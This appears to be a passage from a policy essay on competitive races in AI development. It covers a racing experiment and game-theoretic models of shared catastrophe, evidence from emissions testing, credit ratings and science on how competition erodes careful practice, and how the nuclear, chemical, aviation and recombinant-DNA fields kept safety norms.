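In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If the players chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

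Only players who won or tied for first place could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. At the 60% maximum, for instance, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

The results supported neither of the two main predictions that the researchers had registered before collecting data. They had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play.

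| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices from round 2 on | Expected points each if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 7 |

Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each at every level of risk. At the maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect almost nine-tenths less, but people still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

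Unsafe play was more common at the 10% maximum than at the other two, and the difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison. But the researchers added the 10% condition after seeing how people behaved in the others. Also, 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% condition. In the main regressions, which adjust for nationality and other characteristics, the level of risk had no clear effect.

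The findings behind the paper's title are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after their predictions had failed. The best supported is that players respond to their opponent. In one of the main regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Players who started with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

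Even the link with the opponent's move is less certain than it looks, because some pairs may contain two reckless people whose choices match although neither is reacting to the other. An analysis that allows for differences between pairs gives a smaller effect, which falls just short of statistical significance. The authors warn against reading these associations as causal.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker still. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, those who were behind were more likely to play Unsafe, but the difference was significant in only one of the two full regressions. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate had the opposite sign, with more unsafe play by those who were ahead. This experiment doesn't establish that fear of falling behind motivates unsafe play, but the motive is plausible, and anyone designing a safety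 agreement should probably plan for it.

If people do rush when their rivals rush, safety in a race works like a norm in Bicchieri's sense. In that case, telling developers that the technology is dangerous may change their behavior less than assuring them that their rivals are being careful.

Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model to the results. When its players respond strongly to payoffs, the model predicts almost no unsafe play at the 90% maximum, compared with the 56% observed. It fits best when players respond very weakly to payoffs and often switch strategy at random, so the fit is poor evidence that selection explains what people did.

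Unlike real developers, who cannot escape a worldwide disaster by coming second, losers in the game face no setback, so a player can do well by staying just behind. At the 90% maximum, someone who starts with Safe and then copies an opponent who always chooses Unsafe will lose by half a step but earn about 17 points on average, compared with about 12 for the winner.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game in races with two to five players. The seven models did not share a strategy, and unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily as players were added. Some models could recite the rules but miscalculated the state of the race or the likely payoff, and rewording the same game could change their choices. Language models playing developers are therefore a poor substitute for people, and a worse one for companies.

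### Who bears the disaster?

In the experiment and in the basic model of Han and colleagues, the disaster hits only the careless developer, so a developer that takes a precaution gets its full benefit. The prediction that safety wins when the risk is above 78% therefore doesn't apply when an AI system helps a terrorist but its developer stays in business. The developer's own risk, p_r, is then close to zero, and the basic model predicts that haste will win however great the public danger.

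Han and colleagues tested a version in which a disaster also harms the careless developer's rival, and found the same thresholds in short races. But in that version, a safe developer has already lost the prize by the time disaster strikes, so it has little left to lose. A careless developer also suffers no harm from another developer's disaster. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a shared danger would restrain careless developers.

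*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a shared risk of catastrophe would not restrain competitors. If a catastrophe would hit all of them no matter who caused it, its size does not affect each one's decision, and they race as they would without the risk.

A small calculation shows when this holds. Suppose two developers compete for a prize B. A careless winner causes a catastrophe with probability p, which destroys the prize and makes each developer lose a further D. If my rival is careless, I can expect −pD by staying safe and (1 − p)B/2 − pD by being careless too. Both include −pD, so I should be careless however large D is. If my rival is safe, I can expect B/2 by staying safe and (1 − p)B − pD by being careless. With p at 10%, staying safe is then better when D is more than four times B. A large enough shared catastrophe therefore turns the race into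 something like the Stag Hunt, in which each developer stays safe if it trusts the other to do so.

*Racing to the Precipice* reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, every team gets a payoff of zero if there is a disaster. Teams still cut safety because they mind losing to each other, which the paper calls enmity. Without enmity, they all choose complete safety.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026) models two companies that can adjust their speed continuously. In the model, two equally capable companies can both pause as long as their AI is not too far beyond what safety research can handle, but they race once it is. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all favour restraint. The companies may still race even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI, so technical progress on safety may not be enough without some way for them to coordinate.

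*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three developers that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of catastrophe. In its illustrative example, they get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on how much research they may do. Adding developers makes each of them race harder in the model.

The developers also slow to the coordinated pace if every one of them publishes its capability findings immediately, because no team can get ahead when its discoveries become everyone's. The earlier result that knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous applies when teams don't share their discoveries, so a team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. The model leaves out what criminals or hostile states might do with the published findings.

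The paper also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which audits safety but does not limit speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from moving faster.

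## Does competition wear down careful practice in other fields?

Race models require an assumption about how much a competitor gains from carelessness. In a few other fields, researchers have measured what happens to careful practice as competition increases.

### Garages that test their customers' cars

New York State requires pollution tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't win customers by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010.

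Garages have a financial reason to be lenient in emissions tests. Owners whose cars fail are 11% less likely to return the following year, and those who leave take their repair business with them. Repairs and servicing for a 2006 Jeep came to more than $2,200 a year, and garages typically keep about half of such income as gross profit. A false pass makes the air dirtier, and almost all of that harm falls on other people.

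Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raises a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for its make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Because only 7% of cars fail, this means each rival turns roughly one failure in 80 into a pass. The first rival probably has about three times that effect. Bennett and colleagues calculate that at least 39,000 more cars would have failed over the four years if no garage had a rival nearby.

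Several comparisons suggest that competition for customers makes garages more lenient. Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, have no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also had no clear effect on results for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

Competition also mattered less where cheating was harder. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the car's computer, which then needs some driving before all its self-checks are ready again. The state accepted two unready checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000, but only one on newer cars. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate by 0.25 points among the older cars and by almost nothing among the newer ones. Age may explain part of this difference, since older cars have more failures for garages to hide.

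Bennett and colleagues also conclude that new garages lead the "race to the bottom", but their figures are more mixed. A new garage's pass rate rises about four times as fast with each rival as an established garage's does. With no rivals, though, a new garage's pass rate is almost a percentage point lower, so new garages are more lenient only where they have at least five rivals nearby, and the average garage has 1.6.

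The main weakness of the study is that garages choose where to open, so areas with many garages may differ in other ways. Bennett and colleagues accept that their results don't prove cause and effect. The results also fit both deliberate choice and selection. Managers may have become lenient because they feared losing customers, or strict garages may have closed. Turnover was high enough for selection to matter, since 40% of new garages stopped testing within a year.

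### Mortgages and credit ratings

Mortgage lenders also relaxed their standards as competitors arrived, although competition is harder to separate from other causes here. Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2008), in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, compared areas of the United States during the boom in subprime mortgages, which are loans to riskier borrowers. They found that the entry of large new lenders caused lending standards to fall. Standards also fell more where lenders sold more of their loans to investors, which passes on much of the risk that borrowers won't repay.

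A later version of the paper still found that new lenders contributed to the decline after controlling for house prices and loan sales. But in the version published in 2012, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues emphasized demand. Lenders rejected relatively fewer applicants and gave less weight to the size of a loan relative to the borrower's income in areas where demand for credit grew faster. New lenders are likely to enter areas where demand is growing, so a boom could cause both their arrival and the fall in standards.

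Credit rating agencies assess how likely companies are to repay their debts. Investors use the ratings, but since the early 1970s the rated companies have usually paid for them. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses differences in Fitch's growth between industries to study how the two older agencies responded.

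Their ratings rose with Fitch's share. When that share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step better, such as A instead of A−. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company with itself over time, the effect fell to about one in nine and was only weakly significant.

Ratings also became worse at predicting trouble. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated safer, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high. Becker and Milbourn argue that agencies protect their reputations to earn future profits, which competition reduces. Mistakes also take a long time to show, because agencies first rate many bonds 10 or even 20 years before repayment is due.

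Other researchers dispute the result. Fitch did not expand at random, and Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between its market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that the two older agencies gave government debt higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. Credit ratings are therefore weaker evidence of erosion than car tests.

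### How research methods can get worse without anyone intending it

*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) shows that careful methods can decline even among scientists who never cheat or change their methods. By contrast, a mechanic who wipes a car's computer to hide a fault knowingly cheats.

Their model contains 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, of which only one in ten is true. Each laboratory has a power W, the probability that it detects an effect that really exists, and a level of effort e between 1 and 100. More effort lowers α, the probability of a positive result when the hypothesis is false:

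α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

But careful work takes longer. The probability that a laboratory starts a new study in a given period is:

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. With W at 80%, the formulas give the following results:

| Effort | Studies per period | False positive rate | Papers per period | Share of papers that are wrong |
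|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.63 | 5% | 0.08 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.76 | 20% | 0.20 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 67% | 0.68 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one in the table. The gap depends on how rare true hypotheses are. If half of all hypotheses were true, the least careful laboratory would publish less than three times as many.

To simulate selection, the model picks ten laboratories at random in each period and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten, and the one that has gained the most from its publications founds a new laboratory. The new laboratory inherits its founder's methods, with occasional small random changes. Over many periods, effort falls and false findings multiply. As Smaldino and McElreath point out, rigorous work adds to public knowledge but doesn't help a laboratory's methods spread. In the terms used earlier,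 the retained benefit of rigorous work is close to zero.

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, repeating published studies and penalising laboratories whose findings didn't hold up only slowed the decline in effort. Effort still fell to its minimum even when half of all studies were repeats and the penalty was 100 times what the laboratory had gained by publishing the finding.

The penalty fails because selection favours the laboratories with the best individual records. With enough repeat studies, careful laboratories can do better on average, but a few careless ones escape detection and end up with the top scores. Suppose every careful laboratory scores 50, while a careless one has a 30% chance of escaping detection and scoring 100, and otherwise scores −200. Careless laboratories then average −110. But if five of the ten laboratories in a sample are careless, there is an 83% chance that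 at least one of them escapes and gets the top score, and the next laboratory will inherit its methods. The same could happen in any industry where everyone imitates the current leader, including AI.

The evidence from real science is less dramatic than the model's results. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period, even though a well-known 1962 paper had called for more powerful studies. These figures show that poor methods persisted, but not that good ones declined. Smaldino and McElreath accept that the evidence is not conclusive, and that careers also depend on things like the esteem of colleagues, which can sustain rigour in some fields.

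### Competition between companies can build trust inside them

Cultural group selection also predicts that stronger competition between groups will increase cooperation within them. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele tested this in *The origins of human prosociality* (2018), with companies as the groups. A company whose staff leave the work to one another may survive if it has few rivals, but it will struggle if it has many. In the condition bF > c, tougher competition between companies raises b, the advantage that a group gets from its cooperative members. The study is an unusually direct test because a theory in which competition simply makes people more selfish predicts the opposite.

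The researchers found four pieces of evidence for group selection. One comes from the American states, which deregulated banking at different times between 1978 and 1993. This increased competition in other industries too. Afterwards, more people in those states told a national survey that most people can be trusted. According to ProSocial World (2021), the effect was large enough to raise the share who trusted others from 50% to at least 62% in about a decade.

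People who worked in companies facing more competition also trusted others more. Trusting people might simply choose such jobs, so the researchers followed individual Germans from 2003 to 2013 as they changed jobs. People became more trusting when they moved to more competitive industries.

The last piece of evidence is a laboratory game in which players could keep their money or contribute it to a shared pool. In the competitive version, a group received its pool only if it contributed at least as much as another group. Players contributed more in this version, and UBC's *Outside competition breeds more trust among coworkers* reports that they also expressed more trust in people generally.

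The results fit the theory, but they are stronger evidence that people respond to competition than that selection is at work. In the laboratory, no group died out or attracted imitators. The rules also gave each player a new reason to contribute, since one person's money could decide whether the whole group got paid. Outside the laboratory, workers may adapt to what an employer facing competition rewards, and deregulation may have increased trust in other ways, such as by making people better off.

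It also matters who is competing with whom. Bauernschuster, Falck and Große (2010) studied competition between individuals, not groups, in a game where one player entrusts money to another, who can return some of it. When the players with money to entrust had to compete with one another, the recipients became less trustworthy. The researchers suggest that recipients saw the money as a bid in a contest rather than a sign of good intentions.

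Trust between colleagues is also different from care for outsiders. A company gets much of the benefit when its staff cooperate, but it may get almost none when it protects strangers from pollution or a pandemic. Colleagues who trust one another can even cooperate to harm outsiders. Volkswagen installed devices in its cars that could detect a laboratory test and change how the cars ran during it. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of carmakers, which found that fiercer competition led to more cheating on emissions. Competition could similarly lead an AI company's staff to cooperate more with one another while the company tests less for dangers to the public.

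### Does competition make people behave worse?

In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested how competition affects individuals. They asked independent research teams to design online experiments, each with a competitive and a non-competitive version. They then ran 45 of these designs with 18,123 randomly assigned participants.

The designs varied a lot. In one, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and could lie about it. Everyone earned £0.10 for each puzzle they reported, and people in the competitive version earned a further £0.70 if they reported more than a rival. In another, people did a task and then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity. In the competitive version, the best of 25 players at the task won £10.

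On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.09 standard deviations, which is very small. With an effect of this size, about 53% of people in the non-competitive version would behave better than the average person in the competitive one, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

Results also differed between designs far more than chance would explain. If the effects follow a bell curve, the estimated spread implies that competition would improve behaviour in roughly 30% of designs. The harmful effect was clearer among designs that other teams had rated lower in quality. A single experiment on this question is therefore weak evidence.

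Competition could still seriously erode careful practice in a particular industry, even though the average effect is small. These were online experiments with strangers, and nobody lost customers or a job by behaving well. They also measure how competition changes people's behaviour, whereas selection changes whose practices survive. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, effort collapses even though no laboratory changes its behaviour. But the experiments do count against the idea that competition generally corrupts people, and what a particular market rewards probably matters more.

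### What makes a norm prone to collapse?

Careful practice is most at risk when the people who choose a supplier don't bear the harm, and when that harm appears late or is hard to trace. The table compares the cases on these points and adds share analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found competition had positive effects among these analysts.

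| Practice | Who chooses the supplier | Who bears the harm | When and how it shows | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing cars for pollution | The car's owner | The public | Almost impossible to trace to one garage | More lenient tests |
| Checking mortgage applicants | The borrower | The lender, or investors who buy the loan | When borrowers stop paying, often years later | Lower standards, though rising demand may explain part of this |
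| Rating companies' debts | The company being rated | Investors | When companies default, often years later | Disputed |
| Testing scientific hypotheses | Journals and hiring committees | Readers and the public | Only if someone repeats the study | Less care in the model, no improvement in the data |
| Advising investors on shares | Investors | The same investors | Soon, because forecasts are short-term | Positive |
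| Cooperating with colleagues | The company's customers | The company | In everyday work | More trust |

Credit raters and share analysts both assess companies for investors, yet competition seems to help only the analysts' work. Becker and Milbourn point to two differences: investors pay for the analysts' advice indirectly, and they soon learn whether it was right. The comparison can't show which difference matters more, because analysts differ from raters in both ways.

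The car tests make it easier to tell which features matter. All the garages did the same work, and the public always bore the harm from a false pass. But competition made garages more lenient only when customers could easily go elsewhere and mechanics could easily hide a fault. Harm to outsiders may therefore not be enough to make a norm collapse unless someone can also reward carelessness without getting caught.

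The effect of competition also depends on whether customers want carelessness or just don't notice it. A driver with a faulty car looks for a lenient garage, so a strict garage loses business. Someone who reads a scientific paper doesn't want it to be wrong but usually can't tell if it is. In that case, careful suppliers lose only the time and money that care takes, and giving customers better information could help those suppliers.

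Companies are also more likely to cut corners when they have few other ways to compete. Bennett and colleagues suggest that fixed prices may have pushed garages towards cheating by preventing them from offering discounts. In Thanassoulis's (2022) theoretical model, even a market with many small companies need not be vulnerable to misconduct if those companies respond to new rivals by specialising. AI developers can compete on price and specialise, which may somewhat reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety.

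Competition among AI developers therefore threatens tests of whether a model would help someone make biological weapons more than it threatens tests for mistakes in the work a model does for customers. The harm from a careless weapons test would fall mostly on outsiders, as would the harm from a false pass in a pollution test.

A developer that chooses its outside evaluators and decides whether to give them access again is in much the same position as a driver choosing a garage. If evaluators compete for that access, having more of them could make testing more lenient, unless someone other than the developer assigns them.

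## How have some industries kept costly safety norms?

The owner of an American nuclear plant can't choose a lenient inspector, unlike a driver, who can look for a lenient garage to get a false pass. Besides government inspectors, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that the power companies founded and fund, inspects every plant about once every two years. Its inspection teams are drawn partly from other power companies.

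### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and that December American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The title of Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of what followed, refers to the risk that one careless plant could ruin all the companies. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, the accident stopped the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than 30 years. The commission studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies.

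Even when an accident at one company would hurt the whole industry, a precaution may not be worth its cost to the company that takes it. Suppose a precaution costs one company $1 million a year and prevents $10 million a year in expected losses, spread evenly over the 26 companies that ran American reactors in 2011. The company gets back only about $0.4 million, so it would rather leave the precaution to others. If all 26 take it, each pays $1 million and gains $10 million. Each company so has a reason to support a rule that binds the others, and a yearly penalty of a little over $0.6 million for skipping the precaution is enough to make each one comply.

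INPO's penalties start with an inspection. It takes five or six weeks, two of them at the plant, and involves about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies for that one inspection. They watch people work, including in a simulator, and their reports are not checklists. INPO shares useful lessons with the whole industry without naming the plant.

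INPO grades each nuclear plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and tells them every plant's grade. About 40% of plants get a 1, and 10% to 15% get a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At the dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. The public never learns the grades, but INPO shares them with the chief executives because they are the people best placed to put pressure on a careless company.

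Plant owners have a financial reason, as well as embarrassment, to avoid poor grades. They insure their plants against damage through a mutual company, which can look at the grades and charges less for good ones. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and the insurer's board would quickly discuss ending its cover. By 2011 no company had left. Every member pays for enforcement through its dues, which also addresses second-order free riding. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 per reactor.

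INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. The two meet four times a year, and INPO tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. It has rarely needed to do so. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox counted only two occasions when INPO had revealed its assessment of a plant to the NRC.

### What happened at Peach Bottom

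The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relied in its early years on the power of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to shut plants down. INPO's inspectors found declining performance there in December 1984 and gave the plant the lowest grade a year later. INPO's president wrote to the chief executive of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, and met him privately. The plant's insurer had also arranged to receive INPO's reports. But the plant kept running until 31 March 1987, when the NRC ordered it to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty.

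Documents from the time trace this order to whistleblowers, although the Deepwater Horizon commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted it. In January 1988 INPO's president sent the company's board a history of the case, which Austin (1988), a Philadelphia Electric executive, forwarded to the NRC. In late 1986 the company had hired six engineers from General Electric to help make its operators more professional. The engineers told management what they saw, and when nothing improved they told the NRC. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) also traced the order to information that the NRC received in March 1987. Fixing the problem took whistleblowers and a regulator that could close the plant, after more than two years of bad reports and private pressure had failed.

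INPO had more influence once the plant was shut. It convened a panel of industry executives, which condemned the company's recovery plan, and INPO's president told the company's board that senior management was at fault as well as the operators. Several top executives lost their jobs, and other companies learned that ignoring INPO could end an executive's career. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

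### Did INPO make the difference?

American nuclear plants have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since the 1980s, and by 2011 their radiation accident rate had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. INPO probably contributed, but nobody can say how much. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that when almost every company in an industry joins a programme at once, researchers have no outsiders to compare the members with. New government rules and better equipment may also explain part of the improvement.

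The regulator behind INPO can also yield to financial pressure. In 2001 NRC inspectors suspected corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and prepared an order to close it for inspection. Senior officials held off on issuing the order, partly to protect the plant's finances. Workers later found that leaking fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules to remove requirements it considers outdated and allow more flexibility. If this makes the NRC less willing to close plants, operators may find INPO's criticism easier to ignore.

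INPO's members may not even have been competing, since most were regional monopolies whose prices the states set. A company that spent more on safety didn't lose customers to a cheaper rival. This changed around 2000, when about half of American reactors passed to companies that sold electricity at market prices. The economist Catherine Hausman compared reactors before and after this change in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) and found that safety did not get worse. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut, so its owner keeps much of the benefit of running it carefully. The result suggests that strong safety norms can survive competition, at least where regulators are watching and carelessness reduces profits.

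### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. People who didn't live near the plants did not distinguish one company from another, so an accident at one company could hurt them all, much as in the nuclear industry. The American chemical trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Nash found that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks inherently unsafe.

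Responsible Care had weaker enforcement than INPO. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox note that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress, and one of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association never expelled a company for falling short.

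King and Lenox tested whether this was enough, using government records of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Large and well-known companies were more likely to belong to the programme, as expected, since they had the most reputation to lose. However, companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to belong.

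Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, whose improvement sped up after 1990 while members continued at about their old rate. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they are cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. One possible reason is that membership made careful and careless companies look alike from outside, which helped the careless ones avoid scrutiny.

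Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion using data from 3,278 plants up to 2001. Companies choose whether to join, so a simple comparison of members and non-members might only reflect what kind of company joins. The researchers therefore used conditions at a company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join, but it wouldn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. The method works only if improvements at one plant don't spread to the others.

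On this estimate, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so joining cancelled three to four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain because an earlier draft of the paper found smaller increases, of 7% to 9%, and only in some analyses. That draft measured pollution per employee. Neither version found that members polluted less on average.

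The same programme seems to have prevented accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that membership led to 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gives a smaller estimate of 0.66 fewer, or a fall of about 15% from the same starting rate. Accidents may have fallen while pollution did not because companies keep more of the benefit of preventing accidents. An explosion wrecks the company's equipment and injures its workers, whereas most of the harm from emissions falls on neighbours, who may never trace it to the company.

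### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member, a check the programme had lacked. The system started in 2005, and all members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007. But Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of 1,460 plants over a similar period, found no significant effect on accidents.

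The auditors were checking the wrong thing, because a company could pass by showing that it had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, whatever it emitted. An INPO team, by contrast, watches how operators run the plant. The programme also had less to add by 2002, when the law required 75% of its original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), a draft of the emissions study.

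Certification of this kind can be useful. The draft also reviews research on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that relies on outside audits. The two most systematic studies found that certified plants cut their emissions more than others. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a piece for the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government rules, and that the more successful ones often also use outside checks. Responsible Care introduced outside checks but added little new discipline.

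### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

In the 1950s only one American in five was willing to fly, and there were 14 or 15 major airline accidents a year. By 1991 airlines were operating 10 to 20 times as many flights but had only four or five such accidents a year, so the rate per flight had fallen by at least 96%. Manufacturers and airlines wanted this improvement because passengers frightened by a crash avoid flying altogether, not just the company involved.

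Aviation has kept its safety norms partly through a system for sharing mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had almost done the same thing, and United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of such incidents, removed the names and published the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Punishing carelessness less encourages people to report it, which is worthwhile when most mistakes are honest and would otherwise stay hidden.

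No manufacturer can sell an airliner in the United States until the FAA has approved its design, so a company can't win orders by skipping certification. Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), based on interviews with experts, found little evidence of a race to the bottom in aviation's use of AI and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top. Aviation companies were investing in research on making AI reliable and understandable, and were reluctant to use advanced AI where a failure could cause a crash. Hunt attributed this partly to strict regulation, so the findings apply less to an industry that can release its products without a regulator's approval.

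Even in aviation, competition contributed to a disaster. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its popular short-haul jet with engines that used much less fuel. The following July American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, which would have taken years longer. It decided instead to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, and called the result the 737 MAX.

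The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and the pilots' manuals didn't mention it. Boeing had promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training for the new model, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots did. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. In 2020, after an investigation, a US House of Representatives committee blamed production pressure from competition with Airbus, along with false technical assumptions, concealment and weak oversight.

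The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. In 2011 the Deepwater Horizon commission had praised such delegation as a good example of industry and government sharing experts. The US Navy separates approval from management more strictly. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy introduced a system in which managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved. Before the change, the Navy lost a submarine outside combat about every three years, but by 2011 it had lost none that it had certified under the new system.

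The 737 MAX is a hard case for the idea that a safety norm survives when the company following it keeps the benefit. Boeing's carelessness led to a 20-month grounding in the United States and about $20 billion in direct losses. But in 2011 Boeing faced an immediate and certain loss of orders, while the crashes were seven years away and might never have happened. Competition can't be the whole explanation, since Airbus competed in the same market. However, Boeing was the one trying to catch up, and Airbus's jet sat higher off the ground, so larger engines fitted more easily.

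### The pause on recombinant DNA

Nuclear power, chemicals and aviation tightened their norms after deaths or a reactor meltdown, but geneticists acted before anyone had been hurt. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone some of these experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from tumour viruses.

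Scientists appear to have observed the pause. It lasted until February 1975, when about 140 of them met with lawyers, journalists and officials at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the danger of each experiment. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, made similar precautions a condition of its grants.

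Compliance was fairly easy to check. The field was small, and scientists gain little from an experiment they don't publish, so anyone who broke the rules had to reveal it or give up the credit. In 1977 a team in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the breach led to questions in the US Senate. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval, and the NIH withdrew some of his funding.

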